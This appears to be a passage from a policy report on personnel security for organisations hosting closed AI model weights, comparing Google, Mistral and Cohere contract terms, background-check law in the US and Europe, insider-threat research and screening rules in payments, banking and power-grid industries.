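The rule that only people who need access may have it is more useful than the limit on how many people have it. Under that rule, the customer should remove an engineer's access when the engineer moves to another team or is dismissed. However, none of the four documents sets a deadline for closing a former employee's account. A delay in closing an account allegedly let one of the twin brothers delete government databases.

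It is also unclear how Google's rule applies to contractors. Section 1 of Google's terms lets the customer authorise "employees, agents, and subcontractors" to use the software, but section 4, on security, limits Designated Persons to "employees or agents". Under a strict reading, a subcontractor's engineer could use the software but not back it up. A customer with an outsourced IT department will presumably treat the outsourced engineers as agents, and Google probably expects this, since otherwise the customer would have to hire its own staff to do the backups.

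The same clause complicates repairs. Google refers customers to Cisco, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Server Technology for the warranties on some hardware components, so one of these companies may send the engineer who opens a rack. Because only Designated Persons may have physical access, the customer would apparently have to designate an engineer it has never met. The clause requires only that the engineer have a legitimate need to be there, which a repair satisfies.

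Cohere lets the client's employees and contractors use its products for the client's internal business. It doesn't limit their number or restrict access to those who need it. The client must keep login details secure and give each login to only one person, which makes it easier to work out who did what. But a login to an application is different from administrative control of the server it runs on, and Cohere has no separate rule for people with that control.

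### Passing the duty on to contractors

A flow-down clause requires a customer to impose its own contractual duties on its subcontractors. Without one, the developer can still enforce the contract against the customer, but an outsourced engineer may not have agreed to any duties concerning the model.

Mistral's partner-served terms include a clause on the customer's staff, but it covers only confidentiality. The customer may share Mistral's confidential information with directors, employees and consultants who need it, provided that each has signed a written agreement at least as strict as Mistral's own clause. An engineer who visits once to replace a power supply may not belong to any of these groups. Unless the customer interprets "consultant" broadly, the engineer shouldn't be able to reach the weights.

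Google gets a similar result by combining two documents. Its air-gapped terms classify its models as confidential information. The general terms of its master agreement for US public bodies allow the recipient of confidential information to share it with employees, agents and subcontractors who need to know it and have equally protective duties of confidentiality. A company would sign a different version of the master agreement, but that version probably includes the same clause because it is so ordinary.

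Cohere's clause is less detailed. The client must keep Cohere's confidential information secret, including the products themselves. Cohere allows the client's contractors to be users but doesn't require the client to get a written promise from them.

A signed promise might well have stopped someone like the employee who leaked Mistral's miqu model, who may not have understood how seriously Mistral would treat a leak. It does much less to stop an administrator who has accepted a bribe, because that person already intends to break the rules. None of these clauses requires supervision, financial checks or other measures that might catch such a person.

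### Locks, logs and escorted visitors

Google lists the security measures it expects from customers. The digital measures are access controls, access logs, restrictions on external storage devices, vulnerability scans, firewalls and intrusion detection. The physical measures are secured rooms, building surveillance, a policy for registering and escorting visitors, and a way to track who has custody of the hardware and storage media. Google gives these as examples of "reasonable" measures, so a customer may have to do more.

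Firewalls and intrusion detection mostly protect against outsiders, and an air-gapped system needs them less. The restrictions on storage devices and the custody records are more useful against insiders, because stolen weights would probably leave an air-gapped site on a drive. Custody records also cover failed drives that technicians take away, although Google doesn't specify in these contract terms whether the customer must destroy them.

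A complete ban on portable drives would be impractical because staff use them to carry in new software releases. Customers that operate the system themselves must install each release within 30 days of hearing about it. The customer has to decide who may use a drive, and presumably record that decision.

These measures are all meant to ensure that only Designated Persons can reach the models. The customer doesn't have to stop a Designated Person from working alone or require a second person to approve a copy. The access logs may show that somebody copied a model, but Google doesn't require anyone to read them. The insider who matters most is the person with a good reason to be in the server room, and against that person the clause provides mainly a record of what happened.

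The duty to report incidents has a related gap. Under the security clause, the customer must tell Google about a breach that gives the models to "anyone other than a Designated Person", or that destroys, loses or alters them. This doesn't cover a Designated Person who copies a model onto a private drive and keeps it there. The customer's separate duty to report unauthorised use of Google's software could cover this, but Google classes Gemini as a service, not software. The master agreement for US public bodies requires customers to report unauthorised use of services too, which would close the gap if other customers have the same term. Most customers would surely report such a theft anyway, but Google could make the duty clear by changing a few words.

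Mistral's wording is broader. Customers who run its products on their own infrastructure must report any "suspected or actual" unauthorised access to a product or its weights. The report must include the time, the product affected, the nature and impact of the incident, and the measures the customer has taken or proposes to take. Customers must also take any steps Mistral reasonably requests, at their own expense. The partner-served terms require the same details but omit "suspected" from the main reporting duty. The difference is probably small, because a separate confidentiality clause in those terms covers incidents that "may result" in unauthorised access.

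Cohere's reseller agreement holds the client responsible for misuse of the client's logins, but it doesn't require a client that discovers a contractor has copied a model to tell Cohere. This omission is surprising, since a notice clause requires almost nothing of the client until something goes wrong.

Mistral and Cohere also leave the choice of security measures to the customer. Mistral describes its advice on configuring the customer's machines as recommendations only. But Cohere lets customers install North, its platform for AI agents, only in an environment that meets its minimum requirements, which the agreement doesn't list. Those requirements may cover only hardware and software, but Cohere could also use them to set rules about staff.

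### A clause older than Gemini on the platform

Google's terms dated February 1, 2024 already included the security clause, when the air-gapped system was called Google Distributed Cloud Hosted (Google, 2024). The clause could be older, because that is when the document was last changed. Google Cloud kept the access and security rules under the product's new name in April 2024, and they are essentially the same today.

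Google wrote the clause at least 18 months before Gemini arrived on the platform in August 2025, so it did not have Gemini in mind. Google has not added any personnel measures since. Its main response to having a more valuable model on customers' premises seems to have been the separate rule that Google must operate the model.

Google has also removed its right to audit customers from the current terms. In the version of June 10, 2024, Google (2024) reserved the right to audit periodically whether customers were within the agreed limits on use and were following the section on software, which included a general duty to prevent unauthorised access. This right did not expressly cover the security clause.

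The remaining sentence applies the "Reporting Verification" provisions of the customer's agreement to the security clause. The general terms for US public bodies contain no provision with that name. It is most likely in the schedule for the air-gapped product, a separate document that Google mentions in its terms for resellers. The 2024 versions contained both the audit right and the reference to Reporting Verification, so the reference did not simply replace the audit right.

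Judging by its title, the provision lets Google check reports that the customer submits. It is unclear whether Google may also inspect the server room or ask who the Designated Persons are. The customer decides what number of people is reasonable, and without some such power Google would have no contractual way to learn that number.

Mistral has clearer audit powers over customers who use their own infrastructure. Once a year, it can enter their premises and examine their computer systems to check compliance with the whole agreement. The audit in the partner-served terms covers only the licence and the duties that apply when the contract ends, so it leaves out the clauses on security and confidentiality. Mistral could argue that this audit extends to all the terms because the licence requires the customer to follow them. Cohere can audit the client's use of its products for compliance with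 the agreement, but the agreement contains few requirements about staff. A contractual right to audit does not settle how much an audit can reveal about an insider.

### Could a background check be implied?

None of the four documents in the table mentions criminal records, identity checks, employment history, references or clearances for the customer's staff, and neither do the general terms of Google's master agreement for US public bodies. A few clauses might still require some checking of staff in practice.

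The requirement closest to a check on individuals comes from sanctions law. Cohere forbids clients to make its products available to anyone on a sanctions list, or to use them from certain places, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A careful client would check its administrators' names against the lists and find out where its remote contractors log in from, but Cohere requires only that clients obey the restrictions, not that they make these checks. A North Korean worker using a stolen American identity would pass the name check, but the client would still have broken the agreement.

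Mistral's partner-served terms may indirectly require some customers to vet their staff. Customers with access to the weights must protect them at least as well as they protect their own confidential information "of similar sensitivity". A bank that checks the criminal record of everyone who handles the keys to its payment system would find it hard to justify giving an unchecked contractor the ability to copy Mistral's weights. A marketing agency that checks nobody could give the same contractor access without breaking this rule.

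As a result, Mistral gets the best protection from customers that would have been careful anyway. The terms also require at least the care that a reasonable person would take with similar information, but a customer could plausibly argue that this doesn't include screening, since most companies don't screen their database administrators. It may also be hard to find similar information to compare with, because few companies own a single file that was very expensive to produce and that a thief could use immediately.

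Mistral could also ask for screening under the existing terms. Each party must take the steps that the other reasonably requests to stop the people who receive confidential information from leaking it, so this clause doesn't require any screening unless Mistral asks for it. A request to check the few administrators who can copy a closed model seems reasonable, at least where local law permits it, but a request to investigate everyone who uses the model would not be.

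Mistral AI's *Additional Terms* (2025) set a further duty for customers using its most advanced models, those it classifies as having systemic risk. These customers must reasonably cooperate, on request, with security measures to reduce that risk. The duty appears in Mistral's terms on AI laws, which both of its 2026 documents refer to. Since the EU's code of practice lists background checks, Mistral would have a good argument for requesting them from a host. But the duty applies only if Mistral puts a closed model of that kind on a customer's machines, and Mistral now publishes most of its weights.

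Google would have a harder time finding a screening duty in its own clause. The clause requires reasonable measures to keep everyone except Designated Persons away from the models, and a background check on a Designated Person doesn't do that. Google could argue that a customer can't know whether someone's need for access is "legitimate" without checking who they are. That might support an identity check, but hardly a search of criminal records.

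Two of the companies, Cohere and Mistral, could add an explicit screening requirement within about a year. Cohere can change its agreement by posting a new version on its website. Mistral must give direct customers 30 days' notice of an important change to its terms for deployment on their own infrastructure. A customer that would be seriously worse off can object and keep the old terms until its current subscription period ends or 12 months pass, whichever comes first.

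### What the vendors promise about their own staff

Google treats personnel differently when the customer takes the risk. Under its contracts for Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and Cloud Identity, Google holds the customer's data. In the *Cloud Data Processing Addendum (Customers)*, which is part of those contracts, Google has long promised to run background checks on its own staff as far as the law allows, have them sign confidentiality agreements and give them security training.

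A bank that stores its records in Google's cloud gets a commitment about the staff who look after them, but Google doesn't require the same commitment from a bank that hosts its models on site. Air-gapped customers can also ask for security-cleared operators, but Google's published terms don't require any vetting of the customers' own staff, not even a reference check.

Vendors make these promises partly because customers insist on them. Regulators ask banks and hospitals how their suppliers protect data, and European data-protection law requires companies that process personal data for others to bind their staff to confidentiality. These rules protect the customer's data, not the vendor's weights. Vendors also have little reason to risk a sale by arguing about the customer's hiring.

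Differences in employment law are a weaker explanation. A standard contract has to work in many countries, and some of them restrict what an employer may ask about a criminal record. But Google has the same problem with its own employees, and promises checks only as far as the law allows. It could put the same qualification in a clause for customers.

Mistral's partner-served terms are more even-handed, because their confidentiality clause binds both sides. Mistral's employees and consultants must therefore sign the same kind of written agreement as the customer's. Mistral promises no background checks in these terms, but it tells customers that it has no access to their infrastructure or data, so its staff have much less to misuse.

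Mistral sets stricter requirements for the auditors it sends to reseller customers than for the customer's own consultants. The auditors must come from an outside firm, have no competing interests with the customer and owe a professional duty of confidentiality. A consultant, who might work near the weights all year, needs only the written confidentiality agreement, and could meet the terms while also working for one of Mistral's competitors.

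Cohere promises little about its own staff in the reseller agreement. The confidentiality clause protects only Cohere's information, and Cohere may use subcontractors with no stated conditions on who they are. A client that runs the model on an isolated system needs these promises less, but the reseller's engineers may still visit because Cohere makes the reseller responsible for technical support.

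### Terms that customers negotiate privately

Large customers often negotiate changes to the published terms. Their contracts are private and may require background checks, a named list of administrators or a particular hosting firm. Developers do set private conditions, such as Anthropic's unpublished security requirements for AWS.

The published documents allow for other agreements, which could contain stricter rules about staff. In Google's master agreement for US public bodies, an order form takes priority over the terms on Google's website, so a stricter staff rule in the order form would prevail. Mistral's partner-served terms allow for other written agreements. Customers who buy from Cohere through a reseller also have an order form and terms with the reseller, though those may deal mostly with price and quantity.

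Negotiation can weaken the terms as well. A bank's lawyers might accept the security measures but refuse to let a supplier's auditor examine the bank's computers. A ministry that wants a system no foreign company can access may also be reluctant to give a foreign supplier its administrators' names.

Smaller customers are more likely to accept the standard terms, because they have less bargaining power and fewer lawyers. The published documents are probably close to their whole contract. They are also the least likely to have screened their IT staff on their own initiative.

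## What does clearance vetting do that ordinary employment screening cannot?

Only a government can grant a clearance, so a developer that wanted hosts to check their administrators would have to ask for employment screening. Employment screening can confirm who someone is and find a criminal record. Clearance vetting also covers debts and foreign ties, and it continues for as long as the person has access, though neither process is good at predicting who will steal something.

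### A clearance compared with a background check

In the United States, an applicant for a clearance fills in a long questionnaire about their life. Investigators check the answers, and officials called adjudicators decide, using 13 guidelines on subjects such as foreign influence, debt and criminal conduct. As RAND explains, no single problem automatically disqualifies an applicant, but adjudicators resolve any doubt in favour of national security. A factsheet from DCSA, the Defense Department agency that runs most of the investigations, lists what adjudicators should consider about past misconduct, including the person's age at the time, their motive and whether they have changed.

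The table compares this process with an ordinary American employer's screening. The clearance column describes the investigation for Top Secret access. A Secret clearance involves fewer interviews.

| Item | Clearance vetting | Ordinary employment screening |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Fingerprints, birth and citizenship records | Identity documents and proof of the right to work |
| Work history | About ten years, including gaps | Dates and job titles, if former employers will confirm them |
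| Criminal record | FBI and police files; applicants must also disclose many sealed cases | Court records, through a background-check company |
| Finances | Debts, unpaid taxes and bankruptcies | A credit report, with permission; some states forbid this for most jobs |
| Foreign contacts | Relatives, friends, business interests and travel | Almost never |
| Interviews with acquaintances | Neighbours, colleagues and others the investigator finds | Referees the applicant chooses |
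| Polygraph | Some intelligence agencies and programmes | Illegal for most employers |
| Continuing review | Automated searches for new arrests, debts and other problems | Usually none |
| Duty to report | Foreign travel and contacts, arrests, and colleagues' worrying behaviour | Only what company policy requires |
| Criminal penalties | For lying on the questionnaire and for disclosing secrets | For stealing trade secrets, but rarely for lying to an employer |

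Some of these differences exist because the law bars private companies from searching most government files or giving their staff polygraph tests. Others are mainly a matter of cost. A company could call three former colleagues of every new administrator, or require administrators to report any stranger who offers them money, but few companies do either for their IT staff.

Fingerprints are especially useful against impostors such as the North Korean IT workers, who can pass a commercial check because it normally searches by name and date of birth. If the government has the fingerprints of the American whose identity a worker is using, the worker's won't match. An investigator who talks to that American's old neighbours may also learn that they have never seen the applicant.

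The most important difference is probably that clearance vetting continues after someone is hired. A host that hired an administrator with a clean record in 2016 may never have checked again, even if the administrator has since run up large debts or been arrested. For cleared staff, the US government has largely replaced reinvestigations every five or ten years with automated searches that run continuously.

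The polygraph adds less to clearance vetting than its reputation suggests. Officials can't refuse a clearance based on a polygraph result alone, according to ClearanceJobs (2015), a recruitment site for cleared workers. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph tests while selling secrets to Moscow.

Two of the best-known American leakers were IT workers with Top Secret clearances. Edward Snowden, a contractor who had worked as a systems administrator for the National Security Agency, gave its files to journalists in 2013. Jack Teixeira, an IT specialist in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, shared classified documents with an online chat group despite the vetting, the duty to report and the threat of prison, and received a 15-year sentence in 2024. His supervisors had noticed him looking at intelligence he didn't need for his job, and an Air Force investigation found that some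 of them failed to report it properly. He seems to have wanted to impress his online friends, so his motive may have resembled that of the "over-enthusiastic" employee in the miqu leak.

These cases don't prove that vetting is useless. Several million Americans are eligible to see classified information, and very few are known to have leaked any. But we can't tell how many would have leaked it without vetting, because the government doesn't give uncleared people the same access for comparison.

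### What American law lets a host check

An American host can make most of the checks that a developer is likely to request if it follows the right procedure. The Fair Credit Reporting Act applies when an employer buys a report from a background-check company. The employer must tell the person about the report in a separate document and get their written permission. Before rejecting or dismissing the person because of the report, it must give them a copy and a summary of their rights so that they can correct mistakes. Court records can easily confuse two people with the same name.

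The Fair Credit Reporting Act stops background-check companies from reporting most arrests that are more than seven years old, but not for jobs that pay $75,000 or more, which would include many administrator jobs. It sets no time limit on reporting convictions, but some states do, including California, where the limit is seven years.

The host should order the report itself. The developer doesn't employ the host's engineers, so it may have no right to buy reports on them. It also has little need to read the reports, since the host can confirm that it ran the checks.

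The rules on discrimination changed twice in 2026. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act covers deliberate discrimination and "disparate impact", where a hiring rule excludes more people of one race, for example, without a good enough business reason. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the law, had warned employers since 2012 that disparate impact could apply to criminal record checks. Taft's *EEOC Updates Policy Regarding Employer Use of Background Checks* explained at the time that employers were supposed to reject people only for convictions related to the job.

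In June 2026, the Justice Department declared the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact unconstitutional. In its view, an employer can use criminal-record checks if they are reasonable, useful or serve a valid business purpose. On October 29, the EEOC withdrew its guidance on criminal records, according to Law360's *EEOC Eliminates Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance*.

Zheliabovskii (2026), in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*, points out that the Justice Department's opinion didn't change Title VII and that people can still bring disparate-impact claims themselves. A host that rejected everyone with any conviction could therefore still face a lawsuit. State and local laws also still apply. Contact Center Pipeline (2025), a trade magazine, counts 37 states and 150 cities with "ban the box" policies, which typically delay questions about criminal records until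 later in hiring. Many of these policies bind only public employers, so they affect fewer private hosts than the count suggests.

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 forbids most private employers from requiring or suggesting a lie-detector test. It has exceptions for guard companies, drug manufacturers and some government contractors, and for investigations of a specific loss. After a theft, a company hosting a model might be able to ask an administrator it reasonably suspected to take a test, but it couldn't test every administrator once a year.

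A developer worried about foreign spies might want only American citizens to handle its weights. The Immigration and Nationality Act generally forbids employers with four or more workers from rejecting refugees and many permanent residents because they aren't citizens. The law makes an exception when another law, a regulation or a government contract requires citizenship. A Defense Department contractor may qualify, but a private contract with Google or Cohere isn't enough. An ordinary host that agreed to a citizens-only clause would probably have to break either the contract or the law.

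### What European law lets a host check

European employers have much less freedom to check criminal records. Article 10 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, allows organisations to process data on convictions only under official control or where EU or national law authorises it. A contract with a developer can't provide that authorisation. An administrator's consent can't either, because Article 10 makes no exception for consent, and European regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse a request from their employer.

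The answer therefore depends on national law. German labour courts let an employer ask about convictions relevant to the job, so a bank can ask a cashier about theft but not about drunk driving. By the same reasoning, a host should be able to ask an administrator about computer fraud or the theft of trade secrets.

Many German companies also have a works council, an elected body that represents the employees. The employer needs the council's agreement to use a standard staff questionnaire or general selection rules. In companies with more than 20 employees, individual hires also need the council's approval, which it can refuse only on certain grounds. A works council might well accept checks on five named jobs but object to checks on the whole IT department, which would suit a developer that wanted few administrators anyway.

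The UK kept the GDPR's rule when it left the EU, but British law makes checks easier. An employer with a lawful reason can ask anyone for a basic disclosure, an official certificate of their "unspent" convictions. A conviction becomes spent after a period that depends on the sentence, and the employer must then usually ignore it. In England and Wales, a conviction that led to a prison sentence of a year or less becomes spent one year after the sentence ends, so a basic disclosure may omit a fairly recent crime.

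Some European hosts have stronger grounds for checking staff because society depends on their services. The EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive requires member states to set conditions under which critical organisations can request background checks. The checks can cover people in sensitive roles and anyone, including contractors, with direct or remote access to the organisation's premises or information systems. The checks must confirm the person's identity and look for crimes relevant to the position.

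This could help a developer whose host is a hospital or a power company. But the directive exempts banks and digital infrastructure, including data centres, from this part of its rules, although member states may impose similar ones. The checks are also meant to protect the essential service, so a power company could easily justify checking the people who run its control systems. It would have a weaker case for checking the people who run a copy of Gemini that only summarises contracts on a separate server.

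Another EU law partly fills the gap for data centres. The NIS2 directive on cybersecurity requires essential and important organisations to take measures that include "human resources security". A 2024 regulation specifies that cloud companies, data centres and outsourced IT providers must, as far as feasible, verify the backgrounds of employees whose roles call for it. A European equivalent of Cirrascale would therefore have to do some checking even if the developer never asked. The host must still follow national law on criminal records. In the UK, the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 require operators of essential services to manage security risks, but they don't specifically require criminal-record checks.

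### One request, two hosts

Suppose two manufacturers, one in Ohio and one in Stuttgart, each have 15 administrators, and a developer asks both companies to check those administrators' criminal records for the last seven years.

The Ohio company gives each administrator the separate notice, gets written permission and orders 15 reports. If one shows a four-year-old conviction for identity theft, the company gives the administrator a copy and time to dispute it, then decides whether the conviction matters for the job. If no stricter local rule applies, the company can finish within weeks and tell the developer that it has checked everyone.

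The Stuttgart company can't simply order reports from a private firm. It first has to decide which crimes are relevant and why the check is necessary. If it wants to use a questionnaire or a general rule, it negotiates with the works council. It can then ask each administrator to obtain a certificate of conduct from the Federal Office of Justice. Whether a private employer may demand this certificate is disputed, because it can reveal convictions unrelated to the job. A cautious company would look at the certificate, record only whether it contained a relevant conviction, and hand it back.

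Even then, the German certificate may not show every conviction from the past seven years. It leaves out many minor first convictions. Most fines disappear after three years, while a prison sentence of several years stays on it for at least five years plus the length of the sentence. An administrator fined for data theft five years ago could have a clean certificate in Stuttgart, but the fine would probably appear on a report in Ohio.

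Checking people who already have the job is harder still. A supplier's request would not be a good enough reason for the German company to investigate an engineer who has worked there for 12 years without trouble. If the engineer refused the check, the company could perhaps move them to work that didn't involve the model, but dismissing them would be risky.

If the developer's clause required checks only "as far as the law allows", both companies could comply yet provide very different protection. The Ohio company might check all 15 people, while the Stuttgart company might check only the next person it hires.

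There is also no obvious reason to choose seven years. In the field experiment described in *Increasing the Demand for Workers with a Criminal Record*, 39% of businesses on a staffing platform were willing to take workers with a criminal record. More than half were willing if they could get a limited check covering the past year. The experiment doesn't show whether such a check prevents crime, but a shorter period might be enough for many hosts and easier to justify to a works council.

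### Does a criminal record predict insider misconduct?

The most relevant evidence comes from a series of studies by the US Secret Service and Carnegie Mellon University. One of them, *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005), used court records, investigators' files and interviews to examine 49 cases of computer sabotage by insiders at American organisations between 1996 and 2002. Of the insiders, 38% were system administrators, and 30% had been arrested before.

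A later report in the series, the U.S. Secret Service and CERT's *Insider Threat Study*, covered 52 incidents at IT and telecoms companies over the same period, including theft and fraud as well as sabotage. Of the 47 insiders whose histories the researchers could find, 38% had been arrested before, and more than half of those had several arrests and convictions. This finding doesn't independently confirm the earlier report's, because each report includes about 30 sabotage cases from the same sector, and most of these are probably the same cases.

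The 30% and 38% figures may be weak evidence for checking criminal records, because many Americans have one. Prison Legal News reports an estimate that 28.5% of American adults have a criminal record, based on convictions. The share who have ever been arrested must be higher. Almost all the saboteurs were men, who are arrested more often than women, so an arrest rate of 30% may not be unusual for such a group.

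A proper test would compare the saboteurs with colleagues in the same jobs who did nothing wrong, but neither report includes such a group. The researchers also warn that they could study only known cases. Organisations may keep quiet about incidents, and an insider with no record may be less likely to attract suspicion.

Studies of ordinary workers do have a comparison group. One, which Contact Center Pipeline cites, used data on roughly 10,700 call-centre employees in sales and customer service. It found that those with criminal records stayed in their jobs about 10% longer than those without. Salespeople with a record were about 34% more likely to lose their jobs for misconduct, but in customer service the difference was smaller and less certain. Misconduct included frequent absence. Only 4.5% of all the employees were dismissed for misconduct, so even among salespeople with a record the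 great majority were not.

The largest study followed 1.3 million people who joined the American military between 2002 and 2009. According to UMass Amherst, the sociologist Jennifer Lundquist and colleagues found that 6.6% of recruits with felony records were later discharged for committing an offence, compared with 5% of other recruits. Recruits with felony records were also 32% more likely than similar recruits without them to become sergeants.

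Only about 0.4% of these recruits had felony records. Rejecting all of them would have prevented about 0.5% of the discharges for offences. For each person later discharged for an offence, the military would also have turned away about 14 who were not.

Both studies cover only people whom an employer chose to hire. The military reviewed recruits with felony records individually and presumably accepted the more promising ones, so a host can't infer from the results what would happen if it ignored criminal records altogether. Call-centre workers and soldiers also have little in common with someone who can copy a closed model. The studies suggest that a criminal record is at most a weak warning sign, and that its importance depends on the job.

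### Why most people who fail a check are harmless

When very few people will ever leak a model, most of those who fail even a fairly good check would never have leaked one. In the earlier example, 3,000 administrators each had, on average, a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking the weights in a given year. Suppose 10% of them have a criminal record the check can find, and this group accounts for 30% of the leaks. Someone with a record would then be almost four times as likely to leak as someone without one, a much stronger link than the military study found for offences in general.

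The chance that a person with a record leaks the model this year is the share of leaks by people with records, multiplied by the average risk, and divided by the share of people with records:

0.30 × 0.0001 ÷ 0.10 = 0.0003

That is 3 in 10,000, so of every 10,000 people the check flags, 9,997 are false positives for that year. If the hosts replaced all 300 people it flags here with people who had no record, the chance of at least one leak would fall from 26% to about 21%. That is a reduction of less than a quarter, compared with the third assumed in the earlier example. On average, replacing them would prevent one leak about every 15 years.

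Clearance vetting has the same problem, even if it is much more accurate. Suppose it flagged 80% of future leakers and only 5% of everyone else. It would still flag about 150 of the 3,000 administrators, and prevent roughly one leak every four years. A developer might consider this well worth it, but most of the harm would fall on the 150 people and their employers. This is a good reason to respond to a flag with a conversation or closer supervision rather than automatic rejection.

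### Why a clean record says little about the future

A criminal-record check covers only a person's past, but the motive for a leak often develops after the person is hired. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk*, write that most known insiders turned after joining the organisation, rather than joining with hostile intentions. They add that security specialists still struggle to find reliable signs that someone is becoming a risk. Certain personality traits, such as narcissism, are only weakly linked to harmful behaviour.

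The sabotage cases fit this pattern. Keeney and colleagues found that 85% of the insiders had a grievance beforehand, nearly always about work, and that a particular event or series of events set off 92% of the attacks. The most common trigger was losing their job. No check at hiring could have found a grievance about a dismissal that hadn't happened yet. However, 80% of the insiders had behaved in ways that caused concern, such as arguing with colleagues or missing work, and in almost every such case somebody at work had noticed. Managers who watch for such behaviour may therefore be more useful than a second criminal-record search.

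These were all cases of sabotage, and 84% involved revenge, so grievances may matter less in model theft than these cases suggest. An administrator who accepts a bribe years after being hired might be happy at work. Continuing review might detect this person's sudden wealth or new debt if they fail to hide it.

### What screening is good for

Screening can still prevent some leaks. It is best at exposing false identities, provided the host checks that the applicant is the person in the documents. This doesn't require predicting anyone's behaviour, and it should rarely flag honest applicants, since they can usually prove who they are. A foreign intelligence service may be able to give its agent a convincing history, so an identity check works better against criminals and fraudulent job applicants than against the most capable states.

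Screening can also keep out people who have already committed a closely related crime. The twin brothers accused of attacking government databases had earlier convictions for computer crimes, which are far more relevant to an administrator's job than an old arrest for fighting. A host that looked only for such crimes would flag few people, have a strong reason for each decision, and more easily satisfy both American and German law.

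Some people may never apply if they expect a check. Martin and Mercer describe deterrence as discouraging hostile people from joining and making existing staff feel that they would be caught. This effect is hard to measure because nobody counts the applicants who stay away, so the number of people who fail a check understates what it achieves. Deterrence depends on people knowing about the check, so a host should mention it in the job advertisement.

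## Which further personnel safeguards could a developer write into the contract?

A developer could require hosts to name the people who can copy the weights, check them before giving them access, and end that access on the day they leave. It could also require hosts to put the same duties on their contractors, since outsourced staff are the hardest people to cover. For a model host, the cheapest terms are among the most useful. Banks, shops and power companies already accept similar terms to protect payments, card numbers and the electricity grid.

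### What other industries require

Shops and payment firms that handle card numbers must follow the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024). That version was still in force in summer 2026, when the Council invited comments on it in its *Request for Comments (RFC) Instructions* (2026).

Swift, which runs the network banks use to send each other payment instructions, is a closer comparison because many banks run its software on their own servers. Swift's security framework includes a control on screening the staff who operate those servers. The compliance website Securitm reproduces the full 2022 text. The Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) SWIFT Customer Security Controls Framework 2025* (2026) quotes similar wording from the 2025 version, which still marks the control "A" for advisory.

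NERC's *Cyber Security — Personnel & Training* contains the rules for the North American power grid. NERC sets the grid's reliability standards, which power companies must follow.

| | Card payments | Swift | Power grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must pass a check | New employees who will have access to card-data systems | Employees and contractors who administer Swift-related systems | Employees and contractors with electronic or unescorted physical access to important control systems |
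| What the check covers | Left to the company; may include work history, references, credit and criminal record | Identity, qualifications, work history, legal proceedings, outside business interests and credit | Identity and seven years of criminal records |
| How often | Before hiring | Before appointment, then at least every five years | Before access, then at least every seven years |
| Who verifies it | An assessor, by interviewing HR managers | An independent assessor, if the bank chooses to include this control | NERC or a regional body, using records the company must keep for three years |
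| What follows a failure | The company doesn't meet the standard | Nothing, because the control is advisory | A violation, graded by how many people the company missed |

These checks are much less frequent than the screening every six months that RAND recommends for people with access to weights. The card industry's check is also easy to pass, because an assessor can approve a company after talking to its HR managers, without opening any personnel files.

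Swift's example should discourage a developer that hopes to make screening compulsory. Elevate's *SWIFT CSP Controls* explains that only one control, on data passing to back-office systems, became mandatory for 2026. Screening therefore remains optional, even for people who administer the software that moves banks' money. For the mandatory controls, banks must declare every year whether they comply and have an independent assessor support the declaration. Swift's *Submit KYC-Security Attestation* says Swift may report a bank to its supervisor for failing to comply, or for connecting through a service provider that doesn't.

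NERC's grid rules are the most practical model for a server room. They let a company escort visitors instead of running background checks on them. If a full seven-year search is impossible, the company does as much as it can and records why. The company must also set its own criteria in advance for judging a criminal record. Missing one person's check is a low-severity violation, while missing four or more is severe.

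New versions of the grid standards take effect on April 1, 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). A draft of NERC's *Technical Rationale and Justification for Reliability Standard CIP-004-7* (2023) keeps the seven-year check and adds an exception for first responders in emergencies. A model host needs the same exception, because firefighters should not have to pass a background check before responding to an emergency.

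Mobile operators depend on SIM card factories to protect the secrets inside the cards, much as a developer depends on a host, and they rely on outside inspectors to check those factories. The *Security Accreditation Scheme for UICC Production* (2023) from the GSMA, the operators' trade body, describes how specialist firms spend several days at a factory reading documents, interviewing people and running tests. The GSMA then certifies the sites that comply, and the factories' customers look for that certificate. The GSMA's *Security Accreditation Scheme* (2023) includes a chapter of requirements on personnel security, so the inspection covers staff as well as locks and networks.

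The GSMA's *SAS-SM Guidelines for use of Cloud Services* (2023) divides security duties, including those for personnel, between a company that manages SIM subscriptions and the cloud firm whose machines it uses. A similar document for closed models could specify whether Google, Cirrascale or the customer checks a particular technician.

Film studios have the most similar asset, because an unreleased film is also a large file that nobody can recall once it is public. The Motion Picture Association's security guidelines recommend background checks on the staff of effects, dubbing and editing companies, including their contractors. The association's Trusted Partner Network arranges assessments of these companies and shares the results with studios. Each studio then decides whether to send a company its film, because the network doesn't pass or fail anyone. This system is less strict than NERC's,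 but losing the next film is a serious threat to a small effects company. A bank that uses many AI models would have less to lose if one developer withdrew its model.

### Deciding whom the terms should cover

The terms should cover anyone who can read or copy the unencrypted weights, control the decryption keys, or open the server. They needn't cover employees who only send prompts. The payment card industry similarly makes screening optional for cashiers who see only one card number at a time.

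A developer should first ask the host to cap the number of people with this access and keep a list of their names. Google's air-gapped terms already limit access to a "reasonable number" of people, so the cap would replace that phrase with a specific figure. If each of the 200 hosts in the earlier example had six such people instead of 15, the chance of at least one leak in a year would fall from 26% to about 11%, on the same assumptions. A cap works against every kind of insider because it doesn't depend on judging anyone's motives.

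The cap costs little money but makes rotas harder, because six people have to cover holidays, illness and nights. A host with several sites may struggle. Hosts may also object to giving a foreign company a list of administrators, which criminals could use to find people to bribe. The host could keep the names itself, tell the developer only how many administrators there are and what jobs they do, and let an independent assessor see the full list.

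The list is useful only if someone compares it with the accounts and door passes that are active. NERC requires this comparison every quarter. Elevate found that even some access lists for banks' payment systems had not been formally reviewed for 18 months.

### Checks and signatures

A screening clause should state what the host must check, because "appropriate screening" could mean a phone call to one former employer. A reasonable minimum would be to confirm the person's identity face to face, verify five years of their work history, and check for convictions relevant to the job, as far as the law allows. The host could repeat the conviction check every five years, as banks that follow Swift's advice do.

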